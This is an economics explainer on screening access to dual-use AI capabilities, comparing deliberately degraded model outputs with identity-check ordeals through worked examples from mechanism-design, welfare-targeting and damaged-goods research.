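# Degraded outputs and identity checks as ways to screen access to dual-use AI capabilities

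## What does it mean to screen users with worse outputs or with costly access?

Researchers call an AI model's skill a dual-use capability if it can be used both to protect and to harm. For example, a hospital's security team can use a model to find and repair flaws in the hospital's software, and an extortion gang can use the same model to find flaws that let it lock up patient records and demand a ransom. The two may send the model identically worded requests. A legitimate user, such as the security team, wants the capability for a lawful purpose, while a misuser, such as the gang, wants it to do serious harm.

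A model's developer can see a request but not the person who sent it. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might someone who wants to build a virus that escapes the immune system. Refusing turns away legitimate users, while answering may help a misuser, who can split a plainly dangerous request into several innocent-looking ones. Searching the conversation for clues about the asker's purpose helps little, because the asker can invent one.

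Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set rules for people who have private information, suggests another approach, called screening. The designer sets terms that lead different kinds of people to sort themselves through their choices, instead of guessing who is who. *Costly Multidimensional Screening* (Yang, 2022) retells a parable by the economist Joseph Stiglitz about an insurance company that takes offices on the fifth floor of a building without a lift, so that only people with strong hearts apply.

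An AI developer can screen users in two ways. It can make the output worse, as Anthropic does when a weaker model answers flagged requests to Claude Fable 5, or it can make access burdensome, as OpenAI does when it checks the identity and purpose of applicants to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme.

### What a user gains and loses

A free season pass to a city swimming pool is enough to introduce the terms. A swimmer who would pay up to $60 for an unrestricted pass has a valuation, v, of $60. If the pass admits her on only four days out of five, and all days are alike to her, its quality, q, is 0.8 and it is worth $48 to her. Economists call a deliberate cut of this sort a damage. Suppose she must also spend a morning at the town hall to register, and would pay $18 to avoid it. That burden is an ordeal, and its cost, c, is $18. Her payoff is

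qv − c,

which here comes to $30. She could also swim in a nearby lake, which is worth $10 to her. The lake is her outside option, r, and she will take the pass as long as her payoff is at least r. The $20 by which the pass beats the lake is her rent. For someone who wants a dual-use capability, the outside option might be an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters for anyone to run.

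The two devices differ in who bears the burden. *Screening with Tolls and Damages* (Tokarski, 2025) compares two ways of giving out clinic appointments. If the clinic serves whoever is first in the queue each morning, patients have to arrive hours early, which is about as unpleasant for someone with an untreated injury as for someone who wants a routine check-up. If the clinic keeps a waitlist, the injured patient suffers far more from a month's delay, because she needs the appointment more. The queue is an ordeal, which Tokarski classes as a "toll" along with payments, and the delay is a "damage".

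In a numerical example of the same contrast, one user values a capability at 50, another values it at 200, and neither has an outside option worth anything.

| Terms of access | Payoff if v = 50 | Payoff if v = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Full quality, no ordeal | 50 | 200 |
| Full quality, ordeal of 20 | 30 | 180 |
| 20 per cent damage, no ordeal | 40 | 160 |

The ordeal costs each user 20. The damage costs the first user 10 and the second 40.

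Suppose the developer offers both sets of terms and lets users choose. The user at 50 prefers the damaged version (40 against 30), while the user at 200 goes through the ordeal for the full one (180 against 160). Neither would gain by taking the offer meant for the other, which makes the set of offers incentive compatible. A cinema's cheap matinee and more expensive evening show are incentive compatible if, at the posted prices, pensioners prefer the afternoon and office workers the evening. Users switch from the damaged version to the ordeal at a valuation of 100, where the fifth of the value lost to damage equals the 20 lost to the ordeal. The developer therefore learns from each choice which side of 100 the user is on, but not what she intends to do.

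An ordeal doesn't burden everyone equally. *Comparison of Screening Devices* (Yang, Dworczak and Akbarpour, 2024) accounts for this by describing each person by her rate of substitution, v/c, where v is her valuation and c is her loss per unit of difficulty. Suppose one user values a capability at 200 and loses 100 for every hour she spends on paperwork, while another values it at 50 and loses 10 an hour. Their rates are 2 and 5. If access requires three hours of paperwork, the first user would lose 300, so she gives up, while the second loses 30 and gets through. An ordeal can therefore let in the person who values the capability less, if it burdens her little enough.

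### Welfare offices and slow printers

The argument for screening applicants with burdens comes from the economics of welfare. *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) examines how a government should give out aid when it cannot tell the needy from impostors. In its simplest example, one applicant would gain 100 units of well-being from a benefit and another only 10. An ordeal that reduces an applicant's well-being by 11 units deters the second applicant and leaves the first with a net gain of 89. The ordeal, such as a tedious form or a demeaning interview, has no value in itself and is justified only because it reserves the benefit for the person who gains more from it.

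Nichols and Zeckhauser also showed that a restriction can leave the people who bear it better off. In their example, a government taxes a high-wage worker to help a low-wage one, but it sees only incomes, so the high-wage worker can pose as poor by working less. If recipients can earn as much as they like, the government can transfer at most 1.25 before posing becomes attractive. If recipients may earn no more than 3.6, somewhat less than they would choose, posing becomes less attractive to the high-wage worker, and the transfer can rise to 1.575. The extra money more than makes up for the cap. This works only if the restriction burdens impostors more than intended recipients, and they conclude that the difference must be substantial.

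Later work tested the idea in the field. Making applicants in Indonesia travel to a registration site may have improved the targeting of cash aid, according to a study that Yang and colleagues cite.

Economists have studied deliberate damage mostly by looking at sellers. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) examines manufacturers that deliberately worsen some of their products to charge different buyers different prices. One of its cases is IBM's LaserPrinter E, which was identical to the standard LaserPrinter except that a chip slowed it from ten pages a minute to five (Varian, 1997, *Versioning Information Goods*). The slower printer cost more to make (Hahn, 2002, *Damaged Durable Goods*), but IBM could sell it cheaply to people who printed little and still sell the faster one at a higher price to customers who needed speed.

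The practice is much older than printers. Varian quotes the nineteenth-century French economist Dupuit on railway companies that left their third-class carriages without roofs. Dupuit wrote that the company treated poor passengers this way "not because it wants to hurt them, but to frighten the rich", who might otherwise have bought the cheaper ticket. The poor passengers suffered even though the missing roofs were meant to influence richer ones. Similarly, a developer that weakens its model for everyone to deter a few misusers makes it worse for legitimate users.

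Deneckere and McAfee found that selling a damaged version of a product can benefit both the seller and the buyers. According to Varian, this happens most easily when the seller, without the cheap version, would have sold only to the buyers willing to pay the most, leaving the others with nothing. A developer that would otherwise refuse every question about viral proteins is in a comparable position, since a weakened answer may be more useful to a biologist than a refusal.

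### Two meanings of a cut in proportion to value

The phrase "degrading in proportion to value" can mean two things. It can mean a uniform cut, such as the 20 per cent damage in the table, which takes the same share of value from every user, so a user who values the output more loses more in money terms. It can also mean a cut aimed at whatever misusers value most, which leaves the rest of the output mostly intact.

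For years, airlines aimed a restriction at business travellers by requiring discount fares to include a Saturday night away, as *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) describes. Holidaymakers were often away over the weekend anyway and hardly noticed, while business travellers wanted to be at home and paid the full fare. Nichols and Zeckhauser applied the same idea to welfare. Suppose the government pays $5,000 in cash to people who report an income of $1,000, and some recipients are hiding another $9,000. If it replaces $2,000 of the cash with low-quality housing that the poor recipients would have rented for $2,000 anyway, the poor recipients lose nothing. The impostors, who would normally spend $4,000 on better housing, value this housing at less than $2,000, so they gain less by pretending to be poor.

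McAfee worked out when each kind of cut is profitable for a seller, and the answers are opposite. Suppose one buyer values a product at 50, another values it at 200, and production costs nothing. Selling only the full version, at 200, brings in 200. If the seller adds a version that is uniformly 20 per cent worse, the first buyer will pay 40 for it. The second buyer values that version at 160, so he would gain 120 by buying it at 40. He will buy the full version only if it leaves him at least as well off, so the seller can charge him at most 80. Total revenue falls to 120, with 40 from the first buyer and 80 from the second.

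Suppose instead that the worse version lacks exactly what the second buyer needs, so he also values it at only 40. He gains nothing by switching, so he still pays 200 for the full version, and the seller collects 240 in total.

McAfee proved that when the damaged version costs as much to make as the full one, a uniform cut never increases profit, whatever the mix of buyers. The ideal cut takes as much value as possible from high-value buyers and as little as possible from low-value ones, and it earns the seller as much as she would earn if she could tell them apart. Hahn reaches the same conclusion in a model with two kinds of buyer, where selling a damaged product requires that the damage hurt high-value buyers much more than low-value ones. This is attractive to an AI developer because a well-targeted cut might partly substitute for knowing who the user is.

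Selectivity measures how well a cut is aimed. It is the share of value the cut takes from misusers divided by the share it takes from legitimate users. Any uniform cut has a selectivity of 1. If the buyer at 200 were a misuser and the buyer at 50 a legitimate user, the aimed cut in the example would take 80 per cent of the misuser's value and 20 per cent of the legitimate user's, a selectivity of 4.

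A developer may need more than that, however. IBM and the airlines were glad to have both kinds of customer, and wanted only to stop one kind from paying the other's price. McAfee's model also assumes that a buyer who values the full product more never values the damaged one less. So even an ideally damaged version is worth something to the high-value buyer. In the example it is still worth 40 to him, and he would take it if it were free and he had no alternative. A seller can accept this, but a developer can do so only if what remains in the damaged version is harmless.

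Screening access to a dual-use capability therefore has to meet two conditions. Some offer must give legitimate users a payoff, qv − c, at least as large as their outside option, and every offer that still carries the dangerous capability must give misusers less than theirs. An offer can keep one group in and the other out only if q, v, c or r differs between them. Nichols and Zeckhauser could suppose that the right applicant stood to gain 100 and the wrong one 10, but a developer cannot assume this, because the extortion gang may be the user at 200.

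## Which wastes less when the users who value access most are the ones to serve?

Economists have mostly studied screening in cases where the people who gain most from a good should get it, such as patients waiting for treatment. An AI developer is in the same position when all its applicants are legitimate and it wants to serve those who need a capability most. An ordeal, such as an identity check, then usually wastes less than degrading outputs.

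Tokarski proved this for one scarce good, when everyone has the same outside option. Suppose a designer uses a set of offers that includes a damaged version of the good. According to Tokarski's Proposition 1, she could replace it with offers that involve only tolls, serve the same people and leave nobody worse off. (With two scarce goods, he found, damage is sometimes worth using.)

### Three users and two places

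Suppose a developer can give two users access to a new model, and three people want it. They value access at 40, 60 and 100. Each could instead use an open-weight model, which would be worth 20 to them. The developer wants to serve the two who value access at 60 and 100, but it cannot see anyone's valuation, so it has to set terms that the person who values access at 40 will turn down.

It could impose an ordeal that reduces everyone's gain from access by 20. The user at 40 then gets 20, the same as from the open-weight model, so she stays away, assuming people do so when the options are tied. The user at 60 gets 40, a rent of 20, and the user at 100 gets 80, a rent of 60.

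Alternatively, the developer could halve the quality. The user at 40 would then get 20 and again stay away. But the users at 60 and 100 would get only 30 and 50, so their rents would fall to 10 and 30. Mixing the two devices gives results in between.

| Terms of access | Rent if v = 40 | Rent if v = 60 | Rent if v = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full quality, ordeal of 20 | stays away | 20 | 60 | 80 |
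| Three-quarter quality, ordeal of 10 | stays away | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Half quality, no ordeal | stays away | 10 | 30 | 40 |

All three sets of terms let in the same two people. To deter the user at 40, the developer has to take 20 away from her. An ordeal that does this also takes 20 from each of the others, whom the developer never wanted to deter. A cut in quality that does this takes 30 from the user at 60 and 50 from the user at 100.

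Tokarski's proof shows that a more elaborate menu, with several grades of quality and a different ordeal for each, cannot leave users with more. Start with a user who is indifferent between access and the open-weight model, and so has no rent. Someone who values access at a dollar more gets q dollars more rent from an offer of quality q. Users with higher valuations may choose higher quality, but q never exceeds 1, so rent rises by at most a dollar for each dollar of valuation. The user at 100 values access at 60 more than the indifferent user at 40, so her rent cannot exceed 60. Full quality with an ordeal of 20 gives her that maximum, and gives the user at 60 her maximum of 20.

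Nobody gains from the time that users spend on the ordeal in this example, or from the value that a damage destroys. But Tokarski's result also covers tolls that somebody can use, such as fees. If the developer charged each user 20 instead of making her fill in forms, the users' rents would be the same and the developer would have 40 to spend.

Tokarski leaves out lotteries, partly because people distrust them and find ways round them. When Beijing used the last digit of number plates to decide who could drive on which days, some households borrowed cars with other plates or bought extra cars. But a lottery can waste less than either device. If the developer drew lots for the two places, each user would have two chances in three, and the expected rents would total about 93, against 80 with the ordeal. Screening does better than a lottery only if valuations differ enough. If the keenest user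 valued access at 300 instead of 100, the rents would total 280 with the ordeal, against about 227 with the lottery.

*No Screening is More Efficient with Multiple Objects* (Noda and Okada, 2024) found that the case for screening is weaker still when people can choose among many varieties of a good, because fewer of them then place a low value on their favourite. However, a lottery would let in the user at 40 two times out of three, so it doesn't help a developer that needs to keep out a particular kind of user.

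### How steeply the cost rises

Tokarski notes in his Remark 1 that the argument applies to any two wasteful devices. The better device is the one whose burden on users rises less steeply with how much they value access.

Suppose an application form costs each user 10 plus a quarter of her valuation, perhaps because keener users spend longer on it. The form costs the user at 40 exactly 20, which is enough to deter her. It costs the other two 25 and 35, leaving them rents of 15 and 45, which is worse than the flat ordeal but better than halving the quality. An ordeal that cost keener users less would do better than the flat one. For example, if the professionals who need the model most already had the right documents, and the ordeal cost the three users 20, 16 and 8, the rents would be 24 and 72.

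Tokarski applies the idea to traffic. A road can carry only so many cars at rush hour, so either a toll or a traffic jam has to deter some drivers from travelling then. Everyone who drives at the peak pays the same toll. A jam that deters as many drivers imposes a loss equal to that toll on the marginal driver, who only just thinks driving at the peak is worthwhile, and a larger loss on people with more reason to arrive early. Suppose the marginal driver would pay $5 to avoid the jam and a surgeon on her way to an operation would pay $30. A $5 toll would keep the same number of cars off the road and leave the surgeon $25 better off. If everyone's time were worth the same, the toll would make no driver better off, a result that Tokarski traces to older models of congestion.

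He classes the traffic jam as a damage, unlike the early-morning queue at the clinic, because it delays the arrival the driver wants.

*Screening Frontiers* (Yang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for sellers and governments that can charge prices. In one example, a lottery for a good reduces what each buyer would pay by the same proportion, as a uniform cut in quality does. Demand falls, but its elasticity, the percentage of buyers lost when the price rises by 1 per cent, stays the same. The weaker version is therefore worth less and is no better at separating buyers, so it is best to offer only the full version. This holds for any mix of buyers, and even for a government that cares more about buyers who value the good less.

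### Why the better-targeted ordeal can be worse

In the example with two places, the ordeal burdens all three users equally. Yang and colleagues let people differ in how much an ordeal burdens them and in their welfare weights. A person's welfare weight is the value the designer places on giving her one more dollar.

They judge an ordeal by its targeting effectiveness and its rent provision. Targeting effectiveness is how well the ordeal directs the good to people whose gains matter most to the designer. Rent provision is how much of the good's value recipients keep after subtracting the burden of going through the ordeal.

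Rent provision depends on the rate of substitution, v/c. In the earlier paperwork example, the two users' rates were 2 and 5. To turn away the first user, the designer has to require two hours. At 10 an hour, those cost the second user 20 of the 50 at which she values the capability, so she keeps 60 per cent. In general, a recipient keeps a share of the good's value equal to

1 − (marginal rate ÷ her own rate),

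where the marginal rate belongs to the person who only just gives up. If the second user's rate were 2.1 instead of 5, she would keep less than 5 per cent.

An ordeal therefore leaves people better off when their rates differ widely. Its overall unpleasantness doesn't matter, because if every hour were twice as unpleasant, the designer could require half as many hours.

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with grants of money. In a version with round numbers, a government has two $100 grants for three people, one poor, one middle-class and one rich. It can choose between two tasks, A and B, which cost the three people different amounts.

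| Person | Welfare weight | Cost of an hour of task A | Cost of an hour of task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 3 | $96 | $2 |
| Middle-class | 1 | $98 | $200 |
| Rich | 0 | $100 | $100 |

If the government could tell who was who, it would give the grants to the poor person and the middle-class person. Their gains, multiplied by their weights, would total 400.

Task A achieves the same allocation. If the government requires one hour, the rich person gains nothing by applying, and only the other two apply. But the poor person keeps only $4 of her grant and the middle-class person only $2, so the weighted total is 14.

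Task B sends one of the grants to the wrong person. If the government requires half an hour, the task costs the middle-class person $100, so she gives up. The rich person loses $50 and collects the grant, but his gain counts for nothing. The poor person loses only $1 and keeps $99, so the weighted total is 297. Drawing lots would give about 267, which is also far better than task A.

The gap comes from the rates of substitution. Under task A they range only from 1 to about 1.04, so a task long enough to deter the rich person uses up nearly everything the others could gain. Under task B they range from 0.5 to 50.

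Yang and colleagues proved a general version. One ordeal does at least as well as another, for any supply of the good, if its rates of substitution are proportionally more spread out and its high rates go together more closely with gains that the designer values. When targeting is perfect, an ordeal with a wide enough spread can come arbitrarily close to the result the designer would get with full information, but if there is almost no spread, giving the good to whoever is most willing to complete the task achieves next to nothing.

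They also suggest measuring the spread by making the ordeal 1 per cent harder and seeing what percentage of applicants drop out. If few do, most recipients were far from giving up, and so were keeping much of the value.

Being able to pay someone else to do the task reduces the spread. Suppose anyone could hire a helper for $50 an hour to do task B. The middle-class and rich people would both do so, and the government would have to require two hours of work to bring demand down to two grants. The task would then cost the poor person $4 instead of $1, and the weighted total would fall from 297 to 288.

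A wider spread helps only if it reflects something the designer cares about. For grants of money, Yang and colleagues proved that an ordeal works less well when its burden also varies randomly, in ways unrelated to need. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, find something similar in a model of hiring. AI helps some applicants produce impressive cover letters with less effort than others, and they assume that this skill is unrelated to how well equally qualified applicants would do the job. As the differences in skill grow, the best hiring rule gets closer to ignoring the letters and choosing on credentials and work history alone. In an extreme case, an employer that insists on the letters hires the same people it would have hired without them, and the effort of producing the letters cancels out nearly everything the job is worth to them. A developer that asked applicants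 to write an essay about why they need a dual-use capability could run into the same problem.

### Do ordeals cost everyone the same?

Tokarski's Proposition 1 assumes that they do, but his ranking can still hold with some inequality. In the example with two places, halving the quality costs the user at 100 50, so she is better off with an ordeal that costs her less than that. This limit is two and a half times what the ordeal must cost the user at 40, and she values access two and a half times as much. She therefore prefers the ordeal if her rate of substitution is higher than the marginal user's. If the ordeal cost her four times as much as it costs the user at 40, she would lose 80 and give up, whereas the damage would have left her with a rent of 30.

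Tokarski points out that the people who most need a public benefit may also struggle most with the application, because of language barriers or poor internet access. He suggests many will complete it anyway because they need the benefit so much. He is more worried about fees, which may deter poor people who value the benefit highly.

In *Self-Targeting* (2014), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues worked with the Indonesian government to test whether applications screen out the right people. Their field experiment used a cash programme for the poorest 5 to 10 per cent of households. The programme pays households an average of $130 a year for six years if they pass a test based on about 30 easily observed facts, such as what the roof is made of and whether the family owns a motorbike.

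The researchers randomly assigned 400 villages to two procedures. In half, households had to apply in person, which meant travelling up to a few kilometres, waiting in line and losing about half a day's work. In the other half, officials followed the usual procedure of listing households that might qualify, interviewing them at home and enrolling those that passed the same test.

Requiring an application improved targeting considerably. Beneficiaries in the application villages consumed 21 per cent less per person than beneficiaries elsewhere, and the very poorest households were twice as likely to receive the money. Applicants were even poorer than their possessions suggested, so the procedure identified poverty that the test missed. The researchers estimate that, for the same budget, requiring applications reduced the poverty gap (the amount by which poor households fall short of the poverty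 line) by 29 to 41 per cent more than the usual procedure, even after allowing for the burden of applying. However, only about 60 per cent of the very poor applied.

The burden itself seems to have done little to separate poor households from better-off ones. According to the researchers' model, better-off households mostly stayed away because they expected to fail the test. The test was not very accurate. Even the poorest households rarely had more than a 40 per cent chance of passing, and some households with more than twice the target income had a chance of 5 to 10 per cent. But six years of payments come to $780, so a 40 per cent chance is worth $312 and a 5 per cent chance $39. A morning's trip is much easier to justify for $312 than for $39, even if it is equally burdensome for both households.

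Making the ordeal harder did not improve selection. The researchers randomly varied the distance to the registration site and found that longer journeys reduced applications from rich and poor in roughly equal proportions. An earlier version of *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013) also reports no improvement from requiring both spouses to attend. *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* (Hanna, Alatas and colleagues, 2012), the first account of the experiment, estimated that applicants would have to wait nine hours or more before the extra burden detectably changed who applied.

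An hour of waiting costs a rich household more money, but the lost earnings may hurt a poor household more. Richer households may also have better transport, so an extra kilometre may be easier for them. Tokarski's basic model leaves out differences like these.

Evidence from the United States also suggests that ordeals burden people unequally. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied how closing some local Social Security Administration offices affected applications for disability benefits. As Yang and colleagues describe the study, the closures were close to random, and they changed who applied and what share of applicants succeeded. Most of the effect came from crowding at the offices that stayed open, though the difficulty of applying could also increase more for people who lived near a closed office than for others. Deshpande and Li point out that applying online instead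 can be particularly hard for people with little education or low earnings, because the forms are complicated and no official is there to help.

In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) offered randomly selected elderly people help with applying for food stamps, to make the ordeal easier. Tokarski cites their work as evidence that administrative burdens can improve the targeting of food stamps. He regards the restrictions on what people can buy with food stamps as a damage, and would replace them with stricter application requirements.

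The Indonesian results are a reason for caution about that proposal. A small ordeal backed by a test worked well there, while a larger one mainly reduced the number of applicants. None of these studies compared an ordeal with a damage, so they are better evidence on whether ordeals burden everyone equally than on which device is better. Field studies have also concentrated on who receives a benefit, and Yang and colleagues argue that they have overlooked how variation in rates of substitution affects what recipients keep. In the two-task example, anyone who looked only at who received the grants would have recommended task A.

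### Users whose gains count against the total

In both models, nobody's access does harm, and this is their most important assumption for dual-use capabilities. Tokarski adds up all users' payoffs, so any user's gain counts as a gain to society. Yang and colleagues let the designer give some people's welfare more weight than others', but no weight is ever negative. The worst outcome in their example is that a grant goes to a rich person whose gain counts for nothing. If he used the money to do harm that the government counted as a loss of more than 283, task A would be the better choice, even though it leaves the other two with almost nothing.

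Some models do allow one person's use of a good to affect others. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, studies a regulator who knows the average effect but not how much each person's use affects others. He proves that no menu of quantities and prices can lead people to reveal their own effect, because that effect doesn't change which option they prefer. The regulator can learn only how much they want the good, and must infer from that how much harm or benefit they are likely to cause.

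## What if misusers value the capability most?

Kang's regulator knows only how much people want a good. That is enough when the people who want it most are the ones the regulator should serve. But if misusers want it most, any offer that attracts legitimate users will attract misusers even more.

### Why the keenest user gets at least as much

Suppose a legitimate user values a capability at 100 and a misuser values it at 150. An ordeal costs them both the same, and they have the same outside option, r. The developer designs an offer for each of them, with quality q_L and ordeal c_L for the legitimate user, and q_M and c_M for the misuser. (The derivation below is original, though its steps are standard in mechanism design.)

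The legitimate user will choose the offer meant for her only if

q_L v_L − c_L ≥ q_M v_L − c_M,

and the misuser will choose his only if

q_M v_M − c_M ≥ q_L v_M − c_L.

When the two inequalities are added, the ordeals cancel out, leaving

(q_M − q_L)(v_M − v_L) ≥ 0.

The misuser, who values the capability more, must therefore get at least as much quality as the legitimate user. The same holds if the misuser is turned away, because the outside option works like an offer with a quality of zero and a payoff of r. So if the misuser gets zero quality, the legitimate user must too.

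For example, suppose the developer offers the legitimate user quality 0.8 with an ordeal of 30, which gives her a payoff of 50. The misuser would get 90 from the same offer. Half quality is worth 75 to him, so the developer would have to pay him 15 to choose it instead. But half quality and a payment of 15 would be worth 65 to the legitimate user, so she would take that offer too.

No combination of ordeals and uniform damages can therefore do better than a single offer with no ordeal. If we replace any set of offers with one offer to everybody, at the quality q_L that the legitimate user already gets, she is at least as well off because she no longer bears the ordeal. The misuser gets no more quality than before, so he can do no more harm. Economists call it pooling when everyone gets the same terms because the designer cannot separate users by type.

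A developer that responds by making access harder can drive away legitimate users while keeping misusers. If the outside option is worth nothing, the legitimate user gives up when the ordeal reaches 100, but the misuser continues until it reaches 150. Cutting quality to between 0.2 and 0.3 also drives away only the legitimate user if both could instead use an open-weight model worth 30 to each of them.

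Tokarski uses the same fact. In his model with one scarce good, every set of offers gives the good to the people who value it above some threshold, and those are the people his designer wants to serve.

### Non-responsiveness

Guesnerie and Laffont (1984) proved a more general version in *A Complete Solution to a Class of Principal-Agent Problems*. In their model, a planner sets a person's level of some activity, along with a payment, without seeing that person's circumstances. If people can be ranked by how much they must be paid to do a little more, those who need less must be assigned at least as much of the activity as those who need more. When the planner would prefer the opposite, the problem is called "non-responsiveness".

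Their main example is a public firm run by its workers, who share its income equally and want to maximize income per worker. The planner wants more productive firms to employ more people. But a new worker adds less to the firm's income than the average worker's share, and this gap is usually larger in a more productive firm, so its workers need a larger subsidy to accept her. Any scheme that leads firms to choose different sizes would therefore give the most productive firms the fewest workers. The planner's best option is to give every firm the same number of workers, the number it would have chosen if it couldn't ask firms how productive they are.

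*The Theory of Incentives I* (Laffont and Martimort, 2001) gives a simpler case with a buyer and a supplier. A low-cost supplier makes worse goods, so the buyer would rather order more from a high-cost one. But low-cost suppliers are more willing to produce more, so no set of contracts can get the high-cost supplier to produce more than the low-cost one. If the buyer has to offer both types the same contract, it cannot use anything the supplier reveals about its costs.

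Non-responsiveness doesn't always lead to pooling. Laffont and Martimort's buyer also orders less from high-cost suppliers to limit the profit that low-cost suppliers make from their private information. If low-cost suppliers are common enough, high-cost suppliers end up with the smaller orders, as the incentive constraints require. Morand and Thomas, in *On Non-responsiveness in Adverse Selection Models with Common Value*, also found that the link between the conflict and pooling depends on how such profits enter the model. The developer in the derivation above has no such profits to limit, so a single free offer is always at least as good for it as separate offers.

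### A cap on everyone's capability

The developer still has to choose the common quality. Suppose 10,000 legitimate users value access at 100 each, and one misuser values it more. Nobody has a useful alternative. With access of quality q, the misuser would do harm worth 5,000,000q⁴. If his own gain counts for nothing, the net benefit of access is

1,000,000q − 5,000,000q⁴.

These numbers are invented, but they show how the choice works.

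| Quality | Value to legitimate users | Harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200,000 | 8,000 | 192,000 |
| 0.368 | 368,000 | 92,000 | 276,000 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 312,500 | 187,500 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | −4,000,000 |

The developer should raise quality, q, until a further increase would add as much harm as value. This happens when 20,000,000q³ equals 1,000,000, so q is about 0.37. Above about 0.58, access does more harm than good.

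The cut prevents 98 per cent of the harm, but legitimate users lose 63 per cent of the value. It works by limiting what everybody can do, including the misuser, who still accepts the offer. The developer learns nothing from anyone's choice, and would set the same cap if it knew only the number of legitimate users, what access was worth to them and how much harm to expect.

Adding an ordeal would make things worse. If it reduced each user's benefit by 10, legitimate users would lose 100,000 in total, and the misuser would still accept. If the developer could recognise the misuser, it could turn him away and give everyone else full quality, for a benefit of 1 million. Not knowing who he is therefore reduces the benefit by about 724,000.

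How well a cap works depends mostly on how harm rises with quality. In the example, a model at half quality does only a sixteenth of the harm, so there is a lot of useful capability below the dangerous level. If harm rose with the square of quality instead, the best cap would be 0.1 and the net benefit would be only 50,000. If harm rose in proportion to quality, every increase in quality would do five times as much harm as good, and the developer should offer nothing.

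The number of misusers matters less. If there are ten instead of one, and harm again rises with the fourth power, the best cap falls to about 0.17. The net benefit falls to about 128,000, a little under half of what it was, although the potential harm is ten times as large.

### When misusers value access less

Misusers may not value the capability most, and whether they do may differ between biology and cybersecurity. Suppose the misuser in the example values access at 60 instead. An ordeal with a burden between 60 and 100 now keeps him out and lets the legitimate users in. If the burden is 60, and people again stay away when the options are tied, each legitimate user has a net benefit of 40. The total is 400,000, which is better than the 276,000 from a cap.

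Degrading outputs equally for everyone cannot exclude a misuser whose alternative is worth nothing to him. Half quality is still worth 30 to him and a tenth is worth 6, so he accepts whatever he can get. Degradation can exclude him if he has a useful alternative, but if everyone has the same alternative, Tokarski's result still favours an ordeal over degradation.

An ordeal can be a poor choice even when it separates the two groups perfectly. If the misuser valued access at 90, the ordeal would have to impose a burden of 90, leaving legitimate users with a net benefit of only 10 each, or 100,000 in total. The developer would do better to cap quality for everyone instead. With these numbers, an ordeal alone beats a cap alone only if the misuser values access at less than about 72.

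Legitimate users' and misusers' valuations are likely to overlap. A penetration tester and a burglar who both value a model at 100, find the ordeal equally tiresome and have the same alternatives will make the same choice from any menu of access options. The ordeal can then only screen out people who value the model below a certain level, whatever their intentions.

Suppose 6,000 legitimate users value access at 50, 3,000 at 100 and 1,000 at 200. Of ten misusers, two value it at 50, three at 100 and five at 200.

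| Ordeal | Legitimate users who remain | Misusers who remain | Misusers per 1,000 legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 50 | 4,000 | 8 | 2 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |

The harder ordeal halves the number of misusers, which could be worth doing if each of them would cause a catastrophe. But it also removes nine out of ten legitimate users, so misusers make up a larger share of those who remain than of the original applicants. An ordeal lowers that share only if misusers are rarer among people who value the capability highly than among applicants overall.

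Some sorting may still be possible when the pattern is mixed. Guesnerie and Laffont found that if the planner wants to give more to people who value the good more over part of the range, the best scheme can do so there but has to give a constant amount elsewhere. Suppose bored amateurs value a hacking tool at 20, security professionals value it at 100 and a criminal gang values it at 150. An ordeal could keep out the amateurs, but the gang would get at least as much access as the professionals. Guesnerie and Laffont also assume, in this part of their work, that payments cause no loss to society. Ordeals use up people's time, so a developer would have to check that keeping out the amateurs was worth the professionals' time.

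### When it is best to sell to nobody

Economists have studied a similar problem in the arms trade. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) begins with the example of Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. Several countries were interested in buying nuclear material or weapons. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared what would happen if someone else got them. Ukraine agreed to give up its arsenal, and in 1994 the United States gave it $350 million towards dismantling the arsenal and another $350 million in economic aid.

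In Jehiel and colleagues' model, a seller has one object, and whoever buys it harms the other potential buyers. Suppose three countries each value a weapon at 10, and each would suffer a loss of 8 if one of the others had it. If the seller sells the weapon, it can collect at most 18, all from the winner, who pays 10 for the weapon and 8 to keep it away from the others. If the seller keeps the weapon, it can collect 8 from each country, for a total of 24, by threatening to give the weapon to a rival of any country that refuses to pay. Jehiel and colleagues proved that not selling brings in the most money whenever each buyer would do more total harm to the others than the object is worth to that buyer.

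They then assume that only the buyer knows how much she values the object and how much harm she would do with it. Under any rules that lead buyers to answer honestly, a buyer's chance of getting the object can rise with her valuation, but it cannot depend on the harm she would do. Like Kang's regulator, the seller has to work with the average harm.

In one example, there are two buyers, whose valuations and harms are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without the harm, the seller would sell to the buyer with the higher valuation if it was at least 0.5. Because of the harm, the seller raises this minimum to 0.75. But a buyer who values the object at 0.9 and would do harm of 1 still gets it if the other buyer values it less, even though people would be better off overall if nobody had it.

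Jehiel and colleagues also let harm rise with valuation, but they solve this case only when harm rises slowly enough that the buyer with the highest valuation is still the most attractive customer. Their solution does not cover a misuser who values access slightly more than a biologist does and would do millions in damage.

Unlike Ukraine, an AI developer can also serve any number of users and choose the quality they get, so it has options between selling and not selling. The people who would be harmed are also unlikely to bid. Ukraine could collect money from countries that feared a sale, but hospital patients whose records a gang might steal don't pay developers to withhold the capability.

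### A burden that failed to sort

The argument against ordeals assumes that they burden everyone equally. Yang shows that it can fail when they don't. An insurer might want to sell less cover to high-risk customers, who would normally choose more. It can offer a small, cheap policy that requires a long wait, if high-risk customers mind waiting less than low-risk ones do. Similarly, an ordeal could keep out a misuser who values access at 150 and admit a legitimate user who values it at 100, if the burden on him were at least 50 greater than the burden on her. Identity checks may or may not create such a difference. An ordeal can also burden legitimate users more than misusers, as happened with a proposal to stop junk email.

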